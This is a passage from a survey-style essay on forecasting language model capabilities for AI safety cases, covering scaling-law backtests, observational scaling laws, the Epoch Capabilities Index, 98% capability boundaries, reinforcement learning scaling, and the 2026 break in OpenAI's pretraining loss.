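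A more systematic test came from Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*. They measured pass rates on 128 school mathematics problems and 128 competition problems, using checkpoints from the Pythia family. The target was Pythia-12B, which used about 2 × 10^22 operations. In a series of backtests they fitted a law to checkpoints below some level of compute, predicted the target's score, and then raised the level. (The order here is by compute, not by date.)

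On the school problems, the forecasts and the fitted constants were unreliable unless the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. With those models included, the forecast error levelled off at around 10% of the logarithm of the pass rate. For a true pass rate of 2%, the forecast would fall between about 1.4% and 3.0%, accurate enough for many purposes.

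The team also varied the number of attempts per problem, which matters for misuse because someone who can check the results can keep trying. At a success rate of 1% per attempt, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models with at least about a thirtieth of the target's compute, and even then the errors were larger.

Neither of two alternative formulas was clearly better. One treated model size and the amount of data separately, which gave a closer fit but hardly better forecasts. The other used the probability that a model gives to a reference solution. Its constants were much steadier and barely changed even when the fit used models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were only about as accurate as the others. To use it before training, a developer would also first have to predict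 that probability for the large model.

These results come from one family of models and one target. If the same hundredfold limit applied to a run of 10^26 operations, a developer would need a comparable model trained with 10^24, nearly 50 times the compute of Pythia-12B. Frontier developers could train such a model, but they would then need a large model just to get the warning.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

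All these methods need some signal from the smaller models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) looks for faint signals by sampling a very large number of answers, so that it can measure tiny pass rates. For tasks with emergence, however, the paper reports that it only fitted the curve and was still far from predicting it. Its models had up to 2.4 billion parameters, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) instead uses many published models, and finds smooth curves for four tasks that others had labelled emergent.

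Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tried to create the signal by fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task. They found that fine-tuning brings out an ability in weaker models, and that more examples bring it out in weaker models still. So they fine-tuned small models on varying numbers of examples, recorded the pretraining loss at which scores began to rise for each number, and fitted a curve. They then extrapolated the curve to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to predict the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

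The method was fitted to models with 3 billion parameters and checked on models with 7 and 13 billion. On four standard benchmarks, the predicted loss at which the ability starts to appear was within 0.1 of the true value. For exam questions, the method worked at up to 4.3 times the compute of the best model in the fit. The limit was 3.9 times for school mathematics and only about twice for the other two benchmarks.

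The 0.1 tolerance is generous for such short distances. By the refitted Chinchilla law, a 3-billion-parameter model trained with 10^22 operations and a 7-billion-parameter model trained with five times as many differ by about 0.09 in loss. Guessing that the ability would appear just beyond the last model could therefore often have counted as a success too. Many of the team's errors were much smaller than 0.1, so the method probably does better than this guess, but its record is weaker than the success rate makes it look.

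Snell and colleagues also made a forecast for APPS, a difficult coding benchmark on which Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of problems. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90% interval from 250 to 500 billion. They could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning has a more immediate use in safety assurance, which is to test for abilities that prompting doesn't reveal. If fine-tuning on a few hundred examples can give a model such an ability, tests that only use prompts underestimate what someone who can fine-tune the model could get it to do.

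### Standard benchmarks and dangerous capabilities

The evidence gives some grounds for optimism. A frontier developer controls its training data and can train a ladder of models with a fixed recipe, ending with a large one. It can also score partial progress and test models on far more questions than a public benchmark contains. The ladder forecasts came within 2 points of the actual scores on four well-known benchmarks under roughly these conditions. Many of the irregular trends that Lourie, Hu and Cho found might disappear with better measurement, as they suggest.

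None of these studies predicted a dangerous capability and then checked the prediction. The confirmed forecasts are for exam questions, everyday reasoning, school and competition mathematics, and short Python functions. The forecast for APPS comes closer to a skill an attacker could use, but there is no outcome to compare it with. Snell and colleagues name deception, biological risk and malicious software as reasons for wanting such forecasts. They consider a fourfold increase in compute too short a lead for high-stakes settings.

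These methods would be harder to apply to dangerous capabilities. An evaluator may have only a few dozen realistic tasks, each of them long. With so few tasks, pass rates are imprecise, and because the tasks are long, errors have more opportunity to accumulate and small models score zero. The studies also mostly tested models straight after pretraining, while a safety case has to cover the finished system.

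The survey of emergent abilities mentions forecasting performance on a simpler proxy task as a possible way around this. Small models can already do the proxy task, and performance on it correlates with the ability of interest. But researchers must first establish that correlation using models that already have the ability. For an ability that no model has yet, the proxy's relevance would rest on expert judgment, and the forecast's error would be unknown even if performance on the proxy could be predicted accurately.

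## Studies across published models

Few organisations can afford to train a series of increasingly large models to forecast the next one. But developers publish benchmark scores for hundreds of models, and enough detail about many of them to estimate their training compute, so outsiders can fit a formula to this data instead. Researchers call the result an observational scaling law because it is based on existing models rather than a controlled series of training runs. Many of these models have gone through post-training, so their scores are closer to what a finished system can do.

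### From many scores to a few factors

The simplest observational law relates a benchmark score directly to compute. A score can't go below 0 or above 1, so the usual choice is an S-shaped curve:

score = σ(α + β × log C), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

C is training compute, and α and β are fitted constants. The curve is nearly flat while a task is too hard for the models, steep in the middle, and flat again once they have mastered it. David Owen used such a curve in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024). According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), Owen could predict the average score over many BIG-Bench tasks but not the scores on individual tasks. Gadre and colleagues saw the same pattern in their controlled runs.

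In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) fitted a similar curve to the scores of 4,395 models on 19 of the harder BIG-Bench tasks, using model size in place of compute. Size accounted for 52% of the variation in scores on a wordplay task, but only 12% on a logic puzzle.

One reason for the poor fit is that developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, scored 57.9% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, after about 2.3 × 10^22 operations of training. Falcon-40B scored 57.0% after more than ten times as many. These figures come from the data that Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Their solution was to put a small set of underlying abilities between compute and score:

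- S ≈ θ × log C + ν
- B ≈ γ · S
- E ≈ h × σ(β · S + α)

S is a short list of numbers, usually three, that describes a model's abilities. In the first equation, θ and ν are constants for one model family (models of different sizes that share a training recipe). They measure how efficiently that family turns compute into ability. In the second, B is the model's error rate on a standard benchmark, and γ lists the weight of each ability in it. In the third, E is the error rate on the task of interest, and β, α and h are constants fitted to results from models that have already attempted that task. The constant h adjusts the height of the curve and was 1 in most cases.

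The forecaster begins with the second equation, using principal component analysis. This finds the weighted average of benchmark results that best captures the differences between models, then a second that best captures what is left, and so on. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first factor explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%. The first is close to an overall average, the second gives more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. Within each family, the first factor rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so the first equation also fits well.

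Ruan and colleagues tested the third equation by fitting it to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 operations and predicting the scores of 30 larger ones. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the forecasts were much more accurate than forecasts from compute alone. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. They report that the formulas extrapolated accurately to these models, but this tested the forecasts over only four months.

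Their test on agents, models that act over many steps with tools, was much smaller. They held back the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, so they could test their predictions only on GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one benchmark and only on GPT-4 for the other.

Using the law requires a value for S. For a finished model, S comes from its scores on ordinary benchmarks, so the law predicts the model's score on a hard test from its existing scores on easier ones. For a model that has not been trained yet, S must come from the first equation, which requires smaller models from the same family and a figure for compute. Developers of proprietary models often publish neither. The law may still help evaluators after training. If a model scores far below the curve on a test of a dangerous ability, they should check whether they prompted it badly.

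### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, an organisation that collects data on AI progress, uses a simpler relative of this method, with one factor instead of three. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the formula behind the Epoch Capabilities Index:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability number, while each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60, GPT-4.5's at 2.09 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On an imaginary benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, these three would score about 17%, 59% and 93%.

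A computer fits all these numbers at once. The data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but included only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Enough models shared benchmarks to link the rest, so the index can compare an old model with a new one even if they share none. The published version uses a different scale, which sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026).

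The fit uses neither dates nor compute, so any trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption. On the original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Ho and colleagues forecast by extending this linear trend.

In a backtest, a line fitted to the best models up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's best models. The cut-off was chosen as the worst case because it came just before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after that date was a reasoning model. An automated search for a bend in the whole history found one in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 a year. Extrapolating the older slope for a year after the bend would have given a forecast 0.34 too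 low, about a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues used simulated data to test whether the method could detect a change in pace soon after it happened. It usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but when the pace had not changed, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. They therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further, not as proof.

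It is also hard to predict when models will pass a very difficult test. On a new benchmark, almost every model is on the flat, low part of the S-curve, where scores are a poor guide to how much further there is to go. Ho and colleagues think their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The same error would make a test of a dangerous ability that no model yet has look further out of reach than it is, so forecasts would underestimate the risk.

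The index is also hard to connect to harm. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) notes that Epoch AI does not tie its scale to any quantity that has meaning outside the index, which lets the index combine many benchmarks but makes it harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues concede that it is unclear what a capability score of 3 means. They found that the index predicts METR's time horizons fairly well. A formula fitted to about 60% of the models explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon among the rest. But a developer using the index in a safety case would still have to decide which score is dangerous without help from the method.

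### Forecasting the best model from its release date

Pimpale and colleagues tried to predict the best model's score at a given time, which is closer to what a safety case needs than the average model's score. They compared six methods. Two predict a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. The other four first predict a general measure of ability, then convert it to a benchmark score with an S-curve. That measure is either the first component from a principal component analysis or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one.

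They backtested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models into four groups by release date, then predicted each group after the first by fitting each method to all the earlier groups. The table gives the root-mean-square error, which gives large misses extra weight, for the best models at each point.

| Method | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Release date → first factor → score | 8.2 |
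| Release date → Elo → score | 9.5 |
| Compute → first factor → score | 10.5 |
| Compute → score | 11.9 |
| Release date → score | 12.5 |
| Compute → Elo → score | 19.7 |

The date probably predicts well because it reflects everything that improves over time, including training methods, whereas compute is only one cause of improvement. The date is also public, while developers now seldom disclose compute. But an error of 8 to 10 points is large for such short forecasts. Some test windows covered only two months, and Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence about longer periods. The error figures are also uncertain because they are based on the very few models that were the best of their time.

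They then used the second-best method to make dated forecasts, because Elo ratings were available for nearly all the leading models. The low forecast assumes a simple set of tools and little effort to bring out a model's ability. The high forecast uses the best published results.

| Benchmark | Low forecast, January 2026 | High forecast, January 2026 | 90% reached, high forecast (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
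| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (cybersecurity exercises) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

The forecast for RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks, was a score of 0.73 in January 2026, where 1 is the level of a human expert. The forecast date for models to reach 1 was around December 2026, with an interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

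In November 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and reported a score of 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the high forecast for January and 27 points above the low one. The comparison is loose because Anthropic chose its own tools and settings. The low forecast was meant to be conservative. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that even the high forecast might prove too low, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models, but it was too high, at least for this model.

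The gap between the two forecasts is more troubling than the error in either one. With the simple tools, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but the best published system built on the same model solved 62.2%. Testers' effort therefore added 29 percentage points, about three times the typical error in the backtest. A forecast for a dangerous capability has to state whether it predicts performance with simple tools or with the best system, and a safety case should use the higher forecast, because an attacker can also build better tools.

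The intervals are also wide. The interval for Cybench, the closest of the three benchmarks to a dangerous capability, spans three years. A company could use such a forecast to decide to start preparing safeguards, but hardly to set a deadline for having them ready.

### A boundary that 98% of models stay below

For safety, it matters most how often a model will do much better than predicted, and a typical error does not show this. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a capability boundary, a curve that 98% of models should score below at any given amount of pretraining compute.

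Zhang and colleagues fit the boundary by quantile regression. Ordinary regression penalises misses above and below the curve equally, so the curve runs through the middle of the data. For a 98% boundary, quantile regression adds a penalty of 0.98 for each point of score above the curve and 0.02 for each point below it. Suppose 100 models have the same compute. If 5 are above the curve, raising it by one point reduces the penalty by 5 × 0.98 = 4.9 and adds 95 × 0.02 = 1.9, so the fit improves. If 2 are above, the reduction and the addition are both 1.96, so the curve settles where about 2% of the models are above it. Zhang and colleagues also smooth the penalty slightly and require the curve to be S-shaped and never to fall as compute increases.

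A curve fitted to the best models would depend too much on outliers. One model built on Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48% on a set of hard mathematics problems, while the next best model with the same base scored 8%. The maximum score also tends to rise as people submit more models, even if nobody gets better at training them.

For the main test, they divided the models on a public leaderboard into four periods: up to June 2024, and each of the next three quarters. They fitted the boundary to each period and counted how many models in the next period stayed below it. The intended coverage was 98%.

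| Benchmark | Boundary at 10^24 operations | Coverage in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 70.0% | within 2 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | within 2 points |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | within 2 points |
| MuSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | within 2 points |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 82.8% | too low in the first test |
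| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 53.9% | too low, most clearly in the first test |

The coverage was off by an average of 2.2 points across all six. A flat line that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points, so knowing the compute helped, but not greatly. Even on the models used to fit it, the S-curve was off by 1.8 points.

Mathematics was the clear exception. In a separate analysis by model size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model at the start and end of their data, which covers 2022 to 2026. It rose from 3% to 94% for MATH Level 5. It also rose from 15% to 52% for MMLU-Pro, where the quarterly tests looked stable, so small changes between quarters can evidently add up to a large one over several years.

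They also evaluated 2,400 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that came out between April 2024 and March 2026 and were not on the leaderboard. The old boundaries were still above nearly all the best scores, except in mathematics. The mathematics boundary had moved mostly at the high-compute end, where the most capable models are.

### What the coverage figures are worth for assurance

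Among the studies of published models, this backtest is the most relevant to safety because it states an error rate in advance and then counts the errors. Coverage was within two points of the intended 98% in four of six cases, but two points is a large error for a 98% boundary. It allows anything from no models exceeding the boundary (100% coverage) to twice the intended number (96% coverage). Among 500 new models, 96% coverage means that 20 exceed the boundary instead of 10.

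Telling these cases apart also requires many models. If the true rate is 2%, a group of 100 independent models will still contain four or more exceedances about 14% of the time. The models on the leaderboard are not independent. In the first quarter of 2025, 197 of them were versions of Llama 3 8B and 185 were versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, so the leaderboard contains far fewer separate attempts at building a capable model than entries.

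Coverage doesn't measure how far a model exceeds the boundary either, so a model one point above it counts the same as a model 40 points above it. Zhang and colleagues designed the boundary for people who want to know what score they can realistically reach with a given budget. Setting aside the luckiest 2% of models makes sense for that purpose, but those models may be the ones to worry about in safety assurance.

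The main test also did not extrapolate in compute, because Zhang and colleagues scored each boundary only where the compute of the earlier and later models overlapped. A developer planning its largest run ever would be outside that range. Llama 3 70B, one of the largest base models that appears often on the leaderboard, used about 6 × 10^24 operations, while the largest runs of late 2025 used more than ten times as many.

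The leaderboard contains only open-weight models. Zhang and colleagues fitted similar curves to closed models whose compute is known. On GPQA Diamond, a harder subset of the science questions, scores rose with compute, and the S-curve fitted about as well as a more flexible one. On two mathematics benchmarks, more compute brought no visible gain. They compared curve shapes but did not test whether a boundary fitted to earlier closed models held for later ones, so the coverage figures may not hold for models from the companies that would write the safety cases.

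Zhang and colleagues expect a much better training method to produce too many exceedances in the next period, but developers would already have released the models by then.

### Does the factor measure ability?

Most of these methods depend on a general factor, derived from either principal components or the Epoch index. Psychologists face a similar problem when they infer intelligence or personality from test answers. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. Scores on two mathematics tests should correlate with each other, and more strongly than either does with scores on a history test. If all the tests correlate equally, there is no evidence for a separate mathematical ability.

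Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for model size. In the data on 4,395 models, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared by the 19 tasks, and it rose with the number of parameters. Human populations have no equivalent of model size, so psychologists' standard methods do not allow for it. In a compatible result, Zhang and colleagues found that only the first of the three leading factors in their data rose clearly with compute.

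Kearns also objects that principal component analysis does not account for measurement error. If a model loses points because it answers one benchmark in the wrong format, the analysis treats the loss as a difference in ability. Kearns's alternative allows for such errors and lets model size affect several abilities separately. It finds two large factors, which account for 41% and 36% of the common variation, and some smaller ones, instead of a single dominant factor.

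The evidence for the objection is mixed. Model size explained only about 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. Some of the rest could come from the amount of training data, which the number of parameters does not capture. When Kearns removed the effect of size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial and means that models that are good at one task for their size tend to be good at others.

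Kearns then tested whether the alternative predicts better. Each method estimated the models' abilities from 18 tasks, learned from the weakest 80% of models how those abilities relate to the remaining task, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for observational scaling laws and 3.56 for size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task. Both predicted far better than size alone, which suggests that the factors measure more than size.

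Other studies also find a strong general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that one component accounts for 79.4% of the variation in scores among recent frontier models. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026), the Epoch index has a correlation of 0.95 with an index built from different benchmarks, across 118 model versions. These results show that the factor is stable, but two indices can agree perfectly if both are measuring model size. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) is more informative because it uses an unusual task, in which models forecast events in simulated worlds, such as a strategy game or a measles outbreak. Across 24 models, the combined score had a correlation of 0.86 with the Epoch index. Because the events are simulated, the models are unlikely to have already seen the answers.

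Contamination, where test questions or close copies of them end up in the training data, is the other common worry. Zhang and colleagues tested for it by comparing models' scores on a 2025 mathematics competition with their scores on an older set of problems. If the 2025 questions had leaked, models released after the competition should do better on them than their scores on the older problems would predict. Across 90 models, the difference was in that direction but was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). On an earlier version of the leaderboard, extra compute eventually made little or no difference to scores on five of six benchmarks, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the benchmarks being too old or heavily contaminated. A forecaster who did not account for these problems would have concluded that extra compute no longer improved models.

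What the factor represents may matter little for a pure forecast, as long as the factor's relation to the target score stays the same, but it matters for a safety case because developers can change one ability without changing the rest. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicted, and that Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models scored lower than predicted and Gemini models scored higher. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic puts more effort into coding. If a company trained a model intensively to find software vulnerabilities, the model could depart from the general trend in the same way, and a forecast based on its general capability would underestimate the ability that the safety case is about.

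## Changes in how models are trained

The Chinchilla law has two variables, the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. Its five constants reflect everything else that affects the loss, such as the choice of text, the arrangement of the layers and the training settings. In the simplest kind of regime change, a developer changes one of these factors. The old constants may then no longer describe its models, and the developer needs new training runs to find new ones.

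Trends over time are somewhat more reliable than scaling laws when training methods change. Developers improve their methods every year, so a line through each year's best models already includes a normal amount of improvement, and its predictions become inaccurate only when the pace changes. The same event can therefore make one kind of prediction inaccurate without affecting the other. For example, a developer that suddenly trains with thirty times more compute departs from its trend over time but may stay exactly on its scaling law.

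### New data and longer training

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much training data and model recipes improved between 2019 and 2025. For each year they took a published model recipe and a public collection of text, then trained models on many combinations of the two. Because the training text varied, they could not compare the models by loss, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks. The improvement in data was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in model recipes to 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, a curve from compute to score based on the 2019 data and model recipe would overstate the compute needed with the 2025 versions by a factor of about 44. The experiments used at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of a frontier run, so the factor for large models could be quite different.

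Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10^26 operations, many of them far fewer. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that these included models that advanced the frontier. A forecast based on compute alone would have underestimated those models.

Developers also now train small models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because small models are cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, which is nearly 1,900 per parameter, compared with the recommended 20 or so. The refitted Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 2.02 for this model and 1.97 for a model of the best size for the same compute. Judged by a curve that relates loss to compute alone, Llama 3 8B would appear to have used less than a fifth of its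 actual training compute.

A formula that treats parameters and tokens separately can handle this. Gadre and colleagues predicted the loss of a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 32 times the usual number of tokens, using runs with 300 times less compute. The effects of post-training are harder to predict. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a one-billion-parameter model. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did more than 2% worse after fine-tuning than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A finished model can therefore perform worse than expected even when the forecast of its pretraining loss was accurate.

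### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for correct answers, caused a much larger break. Developers measure pretraining loss on the base model, before this stage begins, so the loss cannot reflect its effects. Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

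His published figures show the size of the effect. The capability scores below, as reported by 机器之心, come from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two companies measure loss on different text, so only losses from the same company are comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
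| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

o1 and o3 belong to OpenAI's series of reasoning models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 do not. A line through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 on Epoch's scale would put o3 at about 128, which is 21 points too low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are about 20 points apart, so the error is about as large as a generation of progress.

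*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates how fast this kind of error builds up. It covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicts each model's score on the Epoch index from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved about twice as fast, so a curve that predicts capability from loss would miss about half of a year's progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for closed models.

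Reasoning models also made scores harder to interpret, because they can use a few hundred tokens or many thousands on a problem, and more tokens often produce a better answer. Epoch AI notes that more compute at the time of use, more reinforcement learning, and models that write out their reasoning all arrived within the same few months. It found that progress sped up on three measures of capability but not on a fourth, which is based on a coding test called WeirdML. This may be because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no external tools. The measured size of a regime change can therefore depend on the test conditions, so a forecast should state the tokens, attempts and tools it assumes.

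### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning does have scaling laws of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one specialised chip) looking for them. They fitted the pass rate on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

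C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning. R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

They used the early part of each training run to predict the rest. For an 8-billion-parameter model, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extrapolated it to 100,000. For a larger model, they extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. The later results followed both curves closely. Some changes to the training recipe altered the performance ceiling, while others mainly altered how quickly the model approached it. A recipe that looked better early on could have a lower ceiling.

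These extrapolations span a factor of two to three, compared with a thousand or more for loss. The ceiling is the main difficulty because it is hard to estimate from early results. For example, two hypothetical runs both start at a pass rate of 20%. One has a ceiling of 60%, with C_mid = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1. The other has a ceiling of 70%, with C_mid = 3,323 GPU-hours and B = 0.86.

| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 70% |
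|---|---|---|
| 500 | 28.0% | 28.2% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 33.1% |
| 2,000 | 40.0% | 39.6% |
| 4,000 | 46.7% | 47.0% |
| 100,000 | 59.2% | 67.5% |

No realistic test could distinguish the two at 4,000 GPU-hours, but they end up 8 points apart. Khatri and colleagues avoided much of this problem by fitting far into each run, but by then the developer had already completed a third to a half of the training.

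A developer planning a larger model also needs to know how the curve changes with model size. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics. Larger models learned more from the same compute and data, though this advantage levelled off as models grew.

Both studies tested models on problems similar to those they had trained on. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of environments (sets of tasks with automatic scoring), according to 机器之心. A law for one collection of mathematics problems cannot predict the effect of adding a hundred environments for finding software vulnerabilities. In a safety case, these laws are most useful for judging whether a training run in progress is likely to keep improving.

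### The break in OpenAI's loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), partly to support a proposal that developers use loss to set limits on themselves. OpenAI measures this loss, which the paper calls log-perplexity, on held-out code from its own codebase.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A loss of 0.91 means GPT-4 typically gave the right next token a probability of about 40%. The loss hardly changed for almost three years, with little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out. OpenAI's gains in that period came almost entirely from post-training and longer reasoning.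 The loss then fell steeply, to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model in November.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time and estimated from the data the date where they meet. They left out the unreleased model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster, though other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

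A forecaster who extended the old trend in OpenAI's loss in February 2026 would have predicted a loss about 0.10 too high by November, an error larger than the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The old trend had also misled people about the direction of change. In early 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned that laws around the world assumed progress through larger pretraining runs, just as evidence suggested that pretraining might be reaching its limits. That was a fair reading of the evidence then, and OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat for another year before falling faster than ever.

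There are three main explanations, and they imply different forecasts.

The acceleration may be real. OpenAI may have become faster at improving pretraining, through better methods, faster growth in compute, AI help with research, or all of these. If so, forecasts should extend the steep line. Pachocki thinks another burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

**Delayed work arriving at once.** OpenAI is widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI's president described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated research and then use the compute it already had in a few quick steps. gw is not certain of this explanation but argues that METR should have treated it as the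 default. If it is right, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up and will end, so the average since GPT-4, about 0.04 a year, would be a better guide to the long run.

**Measurement artefact.** Some of the shape may come from how OpenAI measured the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised this possibility, and OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out dataset is small. The models may also have used different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. GPT-4o's tokenizer differs from GPT-4's. If it splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 is equivalent to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale. Failing to correct for this difference would hide progress before 2026 and exaggerate the bend, but it would not produce the later fall.

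Another objection is that recent models may train on more code, which would make them better at predicting OpenAI's code without being better in general. Ivanov measured the losses of open-weight models on code, web text and other material, and found that the three correlated strongly. The relationship between loss and capability changed little with the type of text. This weakens the objection, although OpenAI's own models could behave differently.

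Delayed work probably explains much of the bend, since it accounts for the flat years as well as the fall, but it doesn't rule out acceleration on top of the catch-up. OpenAI could help settle this by publishing the same losses against training compute, as Raschka (2026) asks in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. If the points lay on one smooth curve, the scaling law would still hold and only the spending would have changed. Small runs with each year's recipe at a fixed compute budget would be even better, because they would isolate improvements in method.

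The choice of rate affects when to expect new capabilities. OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss would reach 0.70 in less than five months at the steep rate and in a year and a half at the average rate since GPT-4. The loss also doesn't indicate which capabilities these will be. When the graph appeared, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would emerge at which level of loss.

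### Why capability indices show no such break

If loss measured general ability, indices of ability should have bent at about the same time, but neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index did. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports an explanation that three METR researchers proposed on 5 December 2026. They think models differ both in how good the base model is and in how effectively they use additional output tokens. Both indices let models use tokens flexibly, so either kind of improvement can raise the scores. The balance between the two has shifted over time in OpenAI's models.

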